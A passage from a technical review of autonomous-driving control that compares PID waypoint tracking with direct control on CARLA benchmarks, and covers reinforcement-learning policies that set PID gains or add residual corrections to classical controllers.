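When a car travels at 5 m/s and its plan has waypoints 0.50 m apart, its speed matches the target. If the next plan has them 0.45 m apart, the target drops to 4.5 m/s, the ratio of actual to target speed rises to 1.11, and the brake comes on.

Averaging the 29 gaps between waypoints doesn't remove this kind of noise. On a straight road, as long as the waypoints stay in order, the gaps add up to the distance from the first to the last, so the target speed depends only on those two points. Any forward or backward shift of the points in between cancels out. With 30 waypoints over three seconds, moving the last one by 0.44 m changes the target by 0.15 m/s, enough to take the throttle from zero to its cap. Pulling it back by 1.3 m triggers the brake when the car is travelling at 5 m/s, and 0.26 m is enough at 1 m/s.

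Errors of this size are common. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its network's plans were on average 0.97 m from the expert's path over the first two seconds. This average doesn't measure how much the plans move between frames, since a plan can be wrong by a metre and stay the same from one frame to the next. But it does show that networks don't place distant waypoints to within a few centimetres, the accuracy this controller would need for steady pedals.

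Sideways jitter in the waypoints adds throttle rather than cancelling out, because it lengthens the gaps that set the target speed. If alternate waypoints sit 5 cm to the left and right of a straight line, each 0.50 m gap becomes 0.51 m and the target speed rises by 0.1 m/s.

The effect also depends on how hard the car brakes. The appendix gives the brake a range from 0 to 1 and the two conditions that switch it on, but no formula for its strength. Suppose the brake is applied fully and slows the car at 8 m/s². In one frame of 0.05 s, the car slows from 5.0 to 4.6 m/s. If the next plan returns to a spacing of 0.50 m, the speed error is 0.4 m/s and the throttle goes to its cap. A 5 cm change in spacing that lasted a single frame would therefore cause brief, hard braking followed by strong acceleration. Real brakes take longer than a frame to build up pressure, and a weaker brake command would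 reduce the braking, but the car would still switch between brake and throttle.

Measurements on another PID controller are consistent with this. In 2026, Wang and colleagues replaced the PID tracker with a learned one and kept the same planner. The brake switched on and off 64% less often, the car's sideways offset fell by 21%, and there were fewer vehicle collisions. The researchers write that their baseline's PID controller kept its score "through short preview and saturated commands", meaning that it used only a short stretch of the path ahead and drove with the pedals at their limits.

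The default controller can also produce rough driving from a steady plan. If the network plans a constant 8 m/s, the throttle stays at its cap until the car passes 5 m/s and then cuts out. Drag slows the car to below 5 m/s, and the throttle returns to its cap. The car stays near 5 m/s while the throttle switches between its cap and zero, and a smoother network wouldn't prevent this.

The length of the plan also matters, because the printed formula averages speed over the whole plan. Suppose the car is moving at 5 m/s and the plan is to hold that speed for two seconds and then brake at 1 m/s². The average speed over a three-second plan is 4.8 m/s, so the brake stays off. Over an eight-second plan it is 2.8 m/s, so the brake comes on immediately, two seconds early. In *Bench2Drive-Plan*, the VAD variants plan three seconds ahead, while PLUTO, a planner that receives the true state of the scene,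 plans eight seconds ahead. Comparing them with identical controller settings is unfair if those settings suit one plan length better.

The 0.4 m/s rule can stop a car from starting. A three-second plan to pull away at 0.2 m/s² averages 0.3 m/s, so the controller holds the brake. The network's next input again shows a stationary car, and if the network has the inertia problem, its next plan is unlikely to be faster.

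### Direct control against waypoints in 2022

Wu and colleagues ran the classic comparison between direct control and waypoints with a PID controller. They trained two networks with the same image encoder and the same inputs. One predicted steering, throttle and brake directly, and the other predicted four waypoints, half a second apart, for two PID loops to follow. Both learned by imitating Roach, an expert trained by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's true state. The researchers trained the networks on 189,000 frames from four CARLA towns and tested them on four routes in two other towns. Each network drove every route three times in each of four kinds of weather, for a total of 48 drives per network.

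| | Direct control | Waypoints and PID |
|---|---|---|
| Driving Score | 32.45 ± 2.23 | 28.29 ± 3.03 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km (share in turns) | 1.25 (50.9%) | 0.85 (38.7%) |
| Collisions with the road layout per km (share in turns) | 0.23 (10.0%) | 0.77 (64.2%) |
| Off-road events per km (share in turns) | 0.59 (46.2%) | 0.74 (62.9%) |
| Blockages per km (share in turns) | 0.41 (50.0%) | 0.77 (64.2%) |

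The four-point difference in Driving Score is weak evidence. If the ± values are standard deviations over the three repeats, a difference that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The infractions are more informative. The waypoint network hit other vehicles about a third less often, but it hit fixed parts of the scene more than three times as often and got stuck nearly twice as often.

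Nearly nine-tenths of the waypoint network's extra layout collisions, compared with direct control, happened in turns. Multiplying each network's collision rate by the share that happened in turns gives about 0.49 layout collisions in turns per kilometre driven for the waypoint network and 0.02 for the direct-control network. Outside turns, the rates were 0.28 and 0.21, but the waypoint network left the road slightly less often than the direct-control network (0.27 against 0.32).

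Wu and colleagues think the cause is probably the PID controllers' poor path-following. The slow build-up of the steering integral would produce this pattern, and they used the same steering gains. But the experiment changed both the network's output and the controller, so the waypoints may have been the cause instead. The waypoints are half a second apart, which at 5 m/s is 2.5 m, and on a bend with a 10 m radius the path changes direction by 14° from one gap to the next. Running the same waypoints through a better tracker would have distinguished between the two explanations.

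They attribute the direct-control network's vehicle collisions to late reactions, since it learned only the command for the current moment. That explanation fits less well, because about three-quarters of the difference in vehicle collisions also came from turns, where direct control had 0.64 per kilometre and waypoints had 0.33. The waypoint network may have hit fewer vehicles there because a car stuck against a kerb halfway round a junction never reaches the traffic on the far side. If so, some of its apparent caution came from its poor cornering.

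The same paper tested a weighted mix of the direct and PID commands. The car counts as turning when at least half of the steering commands in the past second exceeded 0.1. When it is turning, the direct command has a weight of 0.7 and the PID command 0.3. Otherwise the weights are swapped. Mixing the commands from the two separately trained networks this way raised the Driving Score to 45.03, almost 13 points above the better network alone.

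Another result in the paper suggests that much of the benefit came from averaging the two outputs, rather than from using each method in the situations that suit it. Wu and colleagues varied the weights in their full system, which trains both outputs together. Swapping the weights or using a plain average worked about as well, while relying entirely on the supposedly better output did poorly. If two commands have independent errors of equal size, a 70/30 mixture reduces the typical error to 76% of its original size, whichever command gets the larger weight.

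### Why the order reversed on Bench2Drive

On Bench2Drive, the waypoint version of Wu's system does much better than the direct-control version. Guo and colleagues list the waypoint version, TCP-traj, with a Driving Score of 59.90 and a Success Rate of 30.00%, compared with 30.47 and 7.27% for the direct-control version, TCP-ctrl. The mixture of the two, which did best in 2022, has a Driving Score of 40.70, so adding the direct commands made the waypoint driver worse on this benchmark.

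Guo and colleagues report these figures without discussing the reversal, and their table doesn't show whether the two versions match the separately trained pair from 2022. There are several possible explanations, some of which can be roughly checked against the published numbers.

TCP-traj and TCP-ctrl both learned to copy the expert's internal features as well as its driving. Learning those features isn't enough to explain the gap, because TCP-traj scores 49.30 without it, still 19 points ahead of TCP-ctrl with it.

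Shorter routes don't explain it either. If the 2022 rates applied to Bench2Drive's 150 m routes, the waypoint network would still have more of the listed events per route than the direct-control network, about 0.47 compared with 0.37.

The kind of hazard is a more likely explanation. Bench2Drive places far more weight on sudden braking, giving way and similar skills than ordinary routes do. In emergency braking, TCP-ctrl succeeded on 10.00% of routes and TCP-traj on 51.67%. On traffic signs, their success rates were 6.45% and 46.28%. In merging, which depends less on a sudden stop, the two were about equal (10.29% and 8.89%). This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a network trained only on the current command reacts late.

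The expert that produced the training data may also have contributed to TCP-ctrl's weaker results, though nobody has shown this. Bench2Drive's training recordings come from Think2Drive, whose speed varied considerably between runs of the same scenario in the test described earlier. A network that must output one command for situations in which the expert sometimes accelerated and sometimes braked tends to learn something in between. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues observed this effect in their own direct-control network, which produces several candidate commands for each frame. Averaging the candidates often gave a command to coast, which belonged to neither the accelerating nor the braking group. The expert's path can be steadier to copy than its commands, because the car's mass smooths out quick pedal changes.

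The 29-point gap is between one pair of networks and, whatever its cause, does not come from a general weakness of direct control. CIL++, another imitation-trained network that outputs one set of direct commands per frame, scores 59.53 in the tests by Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues, almost the same as TCP-traj.

TCP-traj's score is also uncertain. *Bench2Drive-Plan* reports it as 51.44, more than eight points below the older figure, and doesn't explain the change. The five other networks that appear in both papers' tables also score lower in the newer one, by 3 to 10 points, so a difference in the test set-up seems more likely than a fault in one network. As the previous section described, changing only the scoring protocol moved another model's score by eight points, but nothing in the paper confirms that this happened here. Even 51.44 is well above TCP-ctrl's 30.47, although a re-test might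 have lowered TCP-ctrl's score too.

A more recent comparison instead favors learned control outputs. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* compared a network whose waypoints went to a PID controller, and which had a Driving Score of about 60, with a version of it that was trained further and had learned control outputs. On 217 shared routes, the second version scored 5.16 ± 2.37 points higher, and vehicle collisions fell from 0.66 to 0.42 per route. Because of the extra training, the improvement can't be attributed to the control outputs alone. The learned outputs also introduced a new fault. In 26 of the 42 routes on which the second version got stuck, the learned brake held the car still while the network's own waypoints implied that it should move, mostly at 2 to 3.5 m/s.

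In 2022 the waypoint car got stuck more often but hit fewer vehicles. Here, direct commands reduced vehicle collisions but caused most of the blockages, so neither pattern seems inherent to its method.

### The scores in 2026

Waypoint networks have the highest published scores among those compared here. *Bench2Drive-Plan* lists HiP-AD at 86.77 and SimLingo at 85.07. In *VECTOR-Drive*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached 88.91 with a network that outputs a path and a separate list of speeds. TFv6 scored higher still, at 94.47, in the comfort tests described earlier. The best direct-control result in these papers is 77.90, from the Action Diffusion Transformer (ADT) of Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues.

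| Network | What it outputs | Driving Score | Success Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VECTOR-Drive | path and speeds | 88.91 | 71.82 |
| HiP-AD | waypoints | 86.77 | 69.09 |
| SimLingo | waypoints | 85.07 | 67.27 |
| ADT | steering, throttle, brake | 77.90 | 55.00 |
| TCP-traj | waypoints | 59.90 | 30.00 |
| CIL++ | steering, throttle, brake | 59.53 | 25.57 |
| TCP-ctrl | steering, throttle, brake | 30.47 | 7.27 |

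The nine-point gap between HiP-AD and ADT can't be credited to the PID loop, because networks that share a controller differ by more than that. With the controller unchanged, one planner in *Bench2Drive-Plan* rose from 37.80 to 58.78 when the researchers changed how they sampled the lane map near the car, and VAD rose from 44.31 to 56.38 after changes to its output format, training loss and filtering of detected objects.

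The networks also differed in training data and size. Zhao and colleagues collected about 3 million frames with PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert, and built on a 3-billion-parameter language model. ADT used the benchmark's standard 1,000 clips, two cameras and a much smaller image encoder. A fair test would be to train ADT's encoder twice on the same clips, once with a waypoint output and once with direct commands.

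Papers disagree about which networks output waypoints and which output control commands directly. *Bench2Drive-Plan* lists DriveAdapter as outputting control commands, while Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues count it among the waypoint methods their network beats. Averages for the two groups would therefore depend on whose labels one used.

VECTOR-Drive's output format removes some of the problems in the waypoint-to-pedal procedure. It places one path point per metre for 20 metres, whatever the speed, and gives the next ten speeds separately. The aim point is therefore always available at 4 m, even at very low speed, and a sideways wobble in the path no longer changes the target speed. A jump in the predicted speed would still affect the pedals. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the format by itself, so how much it contributed to the 88.91 is unknown.

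ADT shows what direct control needs in order to work without a tracking loop. For each frame it generates ten candidate commands and executes the one closest on average to the others, so that the car gets a command the network actually proposed. On the ten-route Dev10 set this scored 82.88, against 78.32 for averaging the candidates and 75.23 for using a single one. (The averaging gain agrees with the 2022 result on mixing commands.)

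The network also has to recompute its command 20 times a second. When Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues trained it to predict ten steps of commands but executed only the first, the score fell to 45.19. When it executed several predicted commands before processing a new image, the score was near zero. Direct control at 20 Hz is thus itself a feedback loop, with the camera as the sensor, and nothing corrects the car until a new image is processed.

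This suggests that a PID loop helps most when the network is slow. ADT takes 19.2 ms per frame, within the 50 ms that 20 Hz allows. UniAD-Base, a waypoint network, takes 558 ms in Guo and colleagues' measurements, during which a car at 5 m/s travels 2.8 m. A simulator can pause while the network runs, but a real car keeps moving, so a slow network needs a PID loop to correct the car between plans. The argument for a PID loop is weaker when the network is fast. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues add that path-following controllers usually depend on satellite positioning, which direct control can do without.

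All of these networks, including TFv6, learned mainly from recordings of an expert, so their scores are weak evidence of how a policy trained by reinforcement learning would behave with a PID loop following its output.

### When reinforcement learning chooses the manoeuvre

These systems often use reinforcement learning indirectly. Roach and Think2Drive learned to drive by trial and error, and researchers then trained another network to reproduce the paths from their recorded drives. In TCP-traj, for instance, a PID controller carries out decisions that originally came from reinforcement learning.

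The more direct design uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses from a few actions, such as keep lane, change left, wait or go. A classical planner turns each choice into a path and speed, and a tracking loop follows them. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving in Urban Scenarios* uses this kind of hybrid of reinforcement learning and classical control.

The main advantage is that the policy makes fewer and more meaningful decisions. Suppose a car pulls out at a junction and causes a collision five seconds later. A policy that chooses a manoeuvre every half second makes 10 decisions in that time. With a discount factor of 0.95 per decision, the choice to pull out still receives 60% of the penalty. A direct-control policy at 20 Hz makes 100 decisions, so at the same discount factor the choice receives only 0.6%. Raising the discount factor to 0.995 restores this to about 61%, but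 the training algorithm must still identify which of 100 small pedal movements caused the crash.

This design also changes how reinforcement learning explores, since it has to try actions that may turn out badly. A policy that controls the car directly usually explores through random variation in the steering and pedals. The car's mass averages out much of that variation, so the car shakes without trying anything very different. If the policy instead chooses between "go" and "wait" at a junction, a random "go" produces a complete attempt, which the classical part of the system carries out smoothly.

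The menu also limits what the car can do. If it contains no emergency swerve, training cannot add one. The policy can also still cause jitter by switching rapidly between choices. If it alternates between "go" and "wait" every half second, the tracking loop's target speed jumps between, say, 5 m/s and zero, a far larger change than the 5 cm shifts in waypoint spacing. Designers can require each choice to last a minimum time, or allow a switch only when the new choice is clearly better. But at 5 m/s, a car travels 10 m during a two-second minimum, so safety stops need to be exempt from it.

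Reinforcement learning also differs from imitation in that a policy trained with the tracking loop running adapts to that loop's behavior. If the controller is slow to pull away, the policy can learn to accept only larger gaps in traffic. Retuning the controller afterwards changes the consequences of every choice available to the policy, so a policy that drove well before may need more training. A waypoint network trained on an expert's recordings learns without the controller, so retuning doesn't undo anything it learned, but it also hasn't learned to allow for the controller's faults.

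To find out whether the PID loop helps, researchers would have to train this policy and a direct-control policy with the same reward, sensors and number of simulator steps, then test both on the same routes. Beating CARLA's built-in autopilot or a purely rule-based driver would show the value of learning, but not whether the PID loop helped.

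## The policy sets the gains of the PID loop

Bench2Drive's default controller uses the same six gains at every speed, although a car responds more strongly to steering the faster it goes. A policy can correct for this by changing the gains while the car drives, without replacing the feedback law.

### Why one set of gains doesn't suit every speed

A steering gain that corrects an offset gently at 30 km/h would be violent at 80 km/h, and lowering it to suit 80 km/h would let the car wander at 30 km/h, because steering has a stronger effect at higher speed. *Physics-Informed Direct Data-Driven Gain-Scheduled Control for Improving the Extrapolation Performance* (Yahagi, Koyanagi et al., 2026) lists the mass, dimensions and tyre stiffness of a simulated 1.6-tonne saloon. With those figures, the standard simplified model of a car gives a turning rate of 2.9° per second for each degree of front-wheel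 steering at 30 km/h, and 7.4° per second at 80 km/h. Sideways acceleration is speed times turning rate, so it rises almost sevenfold, from 0.42 to 2.9 m/s² per degree of steering.

Load affects the speed loop more. A van loaded to one and a half times its empty mass accelerates two-thirds as fast as an empty one under the same driving force. Slopes and wet roads also change how the vehicle responds to a command.

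Engineers usually handle changes in speed with gain scheduling, in which a table or formula gives the gains for each speed. The Stanley rule contains a simple schedule, since it divides its offset correction by speed. A learned schedule takes its formula from data or trial and error, and it can give badly wrong gains outside the conditions it was trained on.

Yahagi and colleagues demonstrated this with a proportional-integral steering controller whose two gains were cubic functions of speed. They fitted the eight coefficients to simulated driving at up to 30 km/h, because strong steering tests at higher speeds are dangerous in a real car, and then tested the controller at up to 80 km/h. It tracked well up to 30 km/h. Above that, the proportional gain became negative, so the proportional term steered the car away from its target, and the steering commands became excessive. When they added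 a simple physical model of the car to the fitting procedure, the typical tracking error over the whole test fell by a factor of about 360, or about 46 with sensor noise. Although their method isn't reinforcement learning, a network that sets gains can fail in the same way at speeds not covered in its training.

### A network inside a PID-like formula

The quadratic Q-network that Wang and colleagues published in 2019 builds the feedback law into the policy itself. Q-learning, the kind of reinforcement learning they used, estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. That is easy with nine possible actions but hard with a continuous range. They therefore gave $Q$ a shape whose peak is known in advance:

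$$Q(s,a) = (\mu(s)-a)^T M(s)\,(\mu(s)-a) + V(s)$$

$M(s)$ is never positive, so moving away from $\mu(s)$ can't raise the estimate, and the best action is simply $\mu(s)$. Ordinary networks supply $M$ and $V$. For $\mu$, three small networks supply a transition time $T$, a sensitivity $\beta$ and a maximum acceleration $a_{max}$, which go into two fixed equations:

$$a_{tmp} = \frac{f(\Delta s)}{T^2} + \frac{f'(\Delta s)}{T}, \qquad a = a_{max}\tanh(\beta\,a_{tmp})$$

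Here $\Delta s$ is the difference between the desired state and the current one. Suppose a car joining a motorway is 8 m behind its place in the traffic, and that place is moving 1 m/s faster than the car. Take $f$ as the distance and $f'$ as the relative speed, with $T$ = 4 s, $\beta$ = 1 and $a_{max}$ = 2.5 m/s². Then

$$a_{tmp} = \frac{8}{16} + \frac{1}{4} = 0.75, \qquad a = 2.5\tanh(0.75) \approx 1.59 \text{ m/s}^2$$

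If the network halves $T$ to 2 s, $a_{tmp}$ rises to 2.5. The tanh limits the command to 2.47 m/s², which would otherwise be 6.25 m/s².

The expression has a proportional and a derivative term but no integral term, so it is a PD controller. Like the purely proportional controller in the first section, it leaves a steady error. If a slope reduces the car's acceleration by 0.5 m/s² and nothing else compensates, the car in this example settles about 3.2 m behind its target position.

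The three numbers also have fairly clear meanings. $T$ is how far ahead the controller extrapolates the error, and it sets how quickly the car closes the distance. For small errors and constant network outputs, overshoot depends only on the product $a_{max}\beta$. A car that starts with no relative speed overshoots by about 2% of the initial distance if the product is 2.5, and by 16% if it is 1. The equations don't keep the product high enough, so the policy has to learn to do so from the reward.

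Wang and colleagues tested the design in two simulated motorway tasks. In lane changes, the network controlled only how the car turned, and a standard car-following formula controlled its speed. In ramp merges, the network controlled only acceleration, between −4.5 and 2.5 m/s², and the car followed the centre of its lane. They trained for 6,000 episodes of lane changing and 4,000 of merging, saved twelve checkpoints in each task, and ran 100 test episodes per checkpoint. The average reward rose during training, and the lane-change paths and merging accelerations were smoother at the last checkpoint than at an early one.

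This is weak evidence for the hybrid. The paper argues that a large unstructured network would struggle to learn sensible actions, but it tested neither such a network nor the same formula with fixed numbers. The results show that training improved the policy, but an unstructured network might have improved as much.

### Learned steering gains in simulation and on a bus

Work on steering from the same year used a looser arrangement, in which a network sets how much weight to give each of two classical controllers, a PID loop and pure pursuit. Pure pursuit picks a point on the path some distance ahead and steers along the arc that leads to it. The researchers trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. In two path-tracking tests at up to 35 km/h, the network shifted the weights to balance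 tracking error against sideways acceleration. According to a related journal paper, *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Path Tracking Approach for Autonomous Driving*, pure pursuit is the basic steering method but corrects sideways error inefficiently, so the PID loop handles that error. If the weights are positive and add up to one, the combined command always lies between the two classical commands. This usefully limits what the network can do, although both commands may be wrong in the same direction.

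Ma, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Optimizing Path Tracking Controller for Intelligent Vehicles Based on Reinforcement Learning*, went further and tested learned gains on a real bus. Their steering command adds four terms: the sideways offset, the heading error, and the rate of change of each. An engineer chooses a gain for each term, and the network adds a learned amount to each gain 20 times a second. (They call this PID, but it has no integral term either.)

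Their simulations compare the method with an unstructured policy, which the 2019 lane-change work did not do. A network that steered directly needed between 180 and 600 episodes to learn to complete a lap, depending on the map, while the network that adjusted gains needed two or three. On the hardest training map, adjusting gains reduced training time from 3.6 hours to 18 minutes. Part of the saving must come from the engineer's starting gains, with which the controller steers the car towards the path before any learning.

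At a constant 30 km/h, the learned gains also gave the steadiest driving:

| Standard deviation | Fixed gains | Network steers directly | Learned gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering command | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.047 |
| Sideways error | 0.162 | 0.122 | 0.092 |
| Heading error | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.007 |

The researchers then tested the controller at varying speeds on a map it hadn't trained on. The largest sideways error was 1.11 m with fixed gains and 0.66 m with learned ones, even though the car averaged only 41 km/h with fixed gains and 85 km/h with learned ones. A human driver averaged 52 km/h, with a largest error of 0.61 m.

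However, active disturbance rejection control, a classical method with no learning, did at least as well as the learned gains. It estimates the combined effect of everything pushing the car off course and cancels it. Its largest error was 0.38 m at 50 km/h, against 0.40 m for the learned gains, and 0.37 m at 60 km/h, against 0.69 m. These tests suggest that adapting to conditions works better than fixed gains, but they don't show that learning is better than other ways of adapting.

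The bus was electric, 8 metres long, and had a maximum total mass of 13 tonnes. Ma and colleagues ran it at 8 and 10 km/h, and with speed steps between 0 and 20 km/h, on a route with bends and a roundabout. Training continued on the bus itself, with two safeguards. A conventional controller took over and brought the bus back if it was 0.5 m off the lane centre, and a safety driver took over if it went beyond 0.7 m.

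With learned gains the bus stayed within 0.272 m of its path. The paper says that fixed gains tracked less well but gives no figure for them. It measures steering vibration by the standard deviation of the steering wheel's angle, which was 88.8° with fixed gains, 80.7° with learned gains (9% lower) and 69.1° for a human driver. This is a poor measure of vibration, because even a perfectly smooth drive through the roundabout would give a large standard deviation. The average change in angle per step would have separated jitter from cornering. The largest wheel angle is more informative. It fell from 536° with fixed gains to 403° with learned gains, which suggests that the fixed gains were oversteering somewhere.

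In the log of the gains, the network's addition to the sideways-offset gain varied from 16 on straights to 79 on curves, but its additions to the other three gains had standard deviations of only 1 to 4% of their averages. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from finding better constant values, plus one gain that rises with the curvature of the road. Running the bus with the gains fixed at their learned averages would have tested this. Gains are usually scheduled by speed, which was not among the network's four inputs. The network could partly infer speed from how fast the offset changed at a given heading error.

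### Returning to baseline gains when tuning goes wrong

A policy that learns by trial and error will sometimes try bad gains. Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021), in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to limit the damage. Their method comes from process control, the regulation of industrial plants, and they tested it on a simulated process with a 10-second delay between command and effect. It works as follows:

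1. An engineer chooses cautious baseline gains that are known to be stable. The loop runs with them for one episode, and the squared errors over that episode add up to a benchmark cost.
2. The policy proposes a new set of gains, which stay constant for the next episode.
3. At every time step, a supervisor adds the latest squared error to a running cost.
4. If the running cost exceeds the benchmark, or a chosen multiple of it, the supervisor puts the baseline gains back for the rest of the episode.
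5. The policy receives the cost of the whole episode, including the recovery, as the result of its proposal. It updates its network and proposes again.

The last step discourages the policy from trying similar gains again. The researchers keep the gains constant within an episode partly because switching them quickly can itself make a loop unstable, and partly because gains that last for only one time step are hard to judge.

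In the test with all three PID gains, the policy found good values within 2,000 episodes both with and without the supervisor. Without the supervisor, rewards fell to −40 in quite a few episodes and the worst episode oscillated, while with it no reward fell below −20. Lakhani and colleagues also report that every "implemented" set of gains was stable, but this is partly true by definition, because they count the gains in use at the end of an episode, which are the baseline gains if the supervisor has stepped in. Unstable gains still control the process until the cost reaches the threshold.

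That delay could be dangerous on a road. Suppose a steering loop runs at 20 Hz and its benchmark cost is 100, with errors in metres. A car that stays one metre off its path from the start of the episode adds 20 to the cost every second, so the baseline gains would return only after five seconds. At 15 m/s the car would have travelled 75 m by then, probably partly in the next lane. The limits on the bus were better suited to driving because they applied to the current offset. Another option is to test the gains before using them. *Reinforcement Learning Based Autonomous Vehicles Lateral Control* describes a tuner for PID steering gains that checks the loop's stability before each update.

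The scheme also needs a lot of experience, since two thousand episodes of 200 seconds amount to more than four and a half days of operation. When Lakhani and colleagues slowly changed how strongly the process responded to commands, the policy's performance dropped, then recovered as it learned new gains. An ordinary gain schedule performed consistently throughout, but by the end the policy was slightly better, without the measurement of the change that the schedule required.

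A car measures its own speed accurately, so an ordinary gain schedule can adjust the PID gains for speed without any learning. Learned tuning is easier to justify for load and grip, which are harder to measure, but it would have to learn fast, because grip can change within the length of a bridge.

### The best-tested recent example

The most thorough recent test of learned gains on a vehicle uses pure pursuit instead of PID. (A closer relative, *Adaptive Path Tracking Using a Dynamic PID Controller*, has PPO set PID gains in real time.) Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing*, trained a PPO policy in simulation and ran it on a racing car one-tenth of full size. The steering command is

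$$\gamma = g\,\frac{2y'}{L^2}$$

where $L$ is the distance to the point the car aims at, $y'$ is how far that point lies to one side of the car's heading, and $g$ is a gain. A short $L$ makes the car weave on straights, and a long one makes it cut corners. From the car's speed and the curvature of the path ahead, the policy chooses $L$ between 0.35 and 4 m and $g$ between 0.45 and 1.15.

The design has several safeguards. A filter moves each value only a fifth of the way to the policy's new choice at each step, and the steering command has a fixed limit. If the policy's outputs arrive too late, a simple speed-based rule replaces them. The simulated tests never triggered this rule.

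The researchers trained the policy on one track and tested it on two others. On each track, every controller drove ten laps at the highest speed setting that allowed it to complete all ten. On the real car, all controllers used the same speed profile, with a limit of 6 m/s.

| Mean lap time (s) | Montreal, simulated | Yas Marina, simulated | Real small car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sets $L$ and $g$ | 32.85 | 45.10 | 9.46 |
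| Policy sets $L$ only | 33.23 | 46.04 | 9.61 |
| $L$ rises with speed by a fixed rule | 34.25 | 46.41 | 9.72 |
| $L$ fixed | 41.35 | 52.97 | 9.85 |
| Model predictive control | 48.06 | 64.01 | 15.42 |

(The Montreal figure for the full policy is slightly off. Ten laps with a fastest of 32.18 s and a slowest of 32.88 s can't average more than 32.81 s. The ranking doesn't change.)

The policy had the fastest laps in every test, but the fixed speed rule achieved about five-sixths of the policy's advantage over a constant $L$ on both simulated tracks. On the real car, the policy was 0.26 s faster than that rule, which is about the usual variation between laps. Model predictive control was far slower even on the real car, where every controller had the same speed profile, so its poor result was probably due to how it was set up.

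During training, the reward penalised the policy for departing from a handwritten formula for $L$, which increases with speed and decreases with curvature. At 5 m/s, the formula gives 1.9 m on a straight and 1.2 m on a bend of 5 m radius. The table includes a speed rule that ignores curvature, but not the handwritten formula, so it isn't clear how much the policy learned beyond what its designers had built into the reward.

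Elgouhary and El-Wakeel also conclude that the policy made tracking more accurate and steering smoother, but their tables contain only lap times. Plots of the car's path support the claim about tracking. The paper has no table of command changes, which would help readers check the claim about smoothness.

### What learned gains don't fix

Learned gains are easier to inspect than a network that steers directly. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel plotted theirs against curvature and speed, and the plots show that the policy uses a shorter lookahead distance in bends and hardly changes $g$. If the proportional gain turns negative at 50 km/h, as it might have done in the saloon, an engineer can see this on a graph before anyone drives the car. However, the graph doesn't show why the network outputs those values, and it covers only the situations someone has plotted.

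The commands can also have firm limits, but these must apply to the commands themselves and not only to the gains, because a modest gain times a large error is still a large command. The tanh in the quadratic Q-network and the steering limit on the small racing car both act on the final command.

Gains can still jump, which abruptly changes the commands sent to the car. If a speed loop has an error of 2 m/s and the policy raises the proportional gain from 0.5 to 1, the acceleration command immediately rises by 1 m/s².

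Changing the integral gain can make the command jump even when there is no error. In the first section's example, the integral term alone supplied the 1 m/s² that held the car at 10 m/s. If the program multiplies the stored sum by the current gain, doubling the gain doubles the command to 2 m/s² while the car is at its target speed. Yahagi and colleagues write their integral term this way, but it does less harm there because their gains follow the car's speed and so change gradually. The program in Åström and Murray's textbook multiplies each error by the gain before adding it to the sum, so a new gain affects only new errors. That form is the better choice when a policy changes the integral gain.

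*Optimized self-adaptive PID speed control for autonomous vehicles* (2025) gives some evidence that adapting the gains during driving makes control less smooth. It compared gains optimised in advance by a search algorithm with gains adjusted by a neural network during driving. The network handled disturbances and new target speeds better, but the fixed gains gave smoother and faster control. The network's performance also depended heavily on its starting weights, which makes training runs less consistent. The paper leaves smooth transitions between gains to future work. Filtering the gains smooths these transitions but adds delay. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (2026), a study of drones, has the policy choose from a table of stabilising gains and keep each choice for a fixed number of steps. This limits how often the gains change, but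 not the size of each change.

No choice of gains can correct a bad target either. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel's controller depends on a good racing line and on knowing where the car is. In the 2019 ramp-merging system, a separate module chose the gap in the traffic and signalled the network when to go. If that module picks a gap that a lorry is about to close, changing $T$ only changes how soon the car reaches it.

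## The policy adds a correction to a classical controller

A policy that sets gains can only scale the errors the feedback loop measures. If a car is exactly on its path and pointing along it as a bend begins, those errors are zero, so raising the gains has no effect. A network that adds its own amount to the classical command can start the turn before an error appears. It can also turn the wheel the wrong way, so many designs limit how much it can add.

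### Two ways to combine the commands

The simplest design adds a scaled network output $a_R$ to the base controller's command $u_B$:

$$u = u_B + \omega\,a_R$$

The scale $\omega$ is fixed. If the network's output always lies between −1 and 1 and $\omega$ is 0.1, the final command is always within 0.1 of the base command.

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, take a weighted average instead. In their method, CORE-RL, the network produces a complete command $u_\theta$, and a weight $\lambda$ sets how much the base controller counts:

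$$u = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,u_\theta + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,u_B = u_B + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,(u_\theta - u_B)$$

At $\lambda = 4$ the base controller supplies 80% of the command and the network 20%. The right-hand version expresses the same command as the base command plus a correction, which is one-fifth of the network's command minus the base command. If steering runs from −1 to 1, the two commands can differ by at most 2, so the average stays within 0.4 of the base command. Cheng and colleagues prove that the average minimises $(u-u_\theta)^2 + \lambda\,(u-u_B)^2$, so a larger $\lambda$ penalises departures from the base controller more heavily.

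The base controller's feedback keeps the car near its path by opposing the network's correction. A cap on the command isn't enough, because even a small constant steering error would take the car off the road in a few seconds if nothing opposed it. Suppose the base controller steers back by 0.5 of full lock per metre of sideways offset, and the network constantly adds 0.1 of full lock to the left. The car drifts left until the base controller is steering 0.1 to the right, which happens at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 m. The offset is proportional to the correction, so doubling the cap doubles the largest steady offset.

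The weighted form is less strict in this example because it also weakens the base controller. At $\lambda = 4$ the feedback drops to 0.4 per metre, and a network that outputs full left lock contributes 0.2, so the car settles half a metre off its path. Both calculations assume that the base controller still stabilises the car. Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this assumption for one type of base controller, in a proof examined in the next section.

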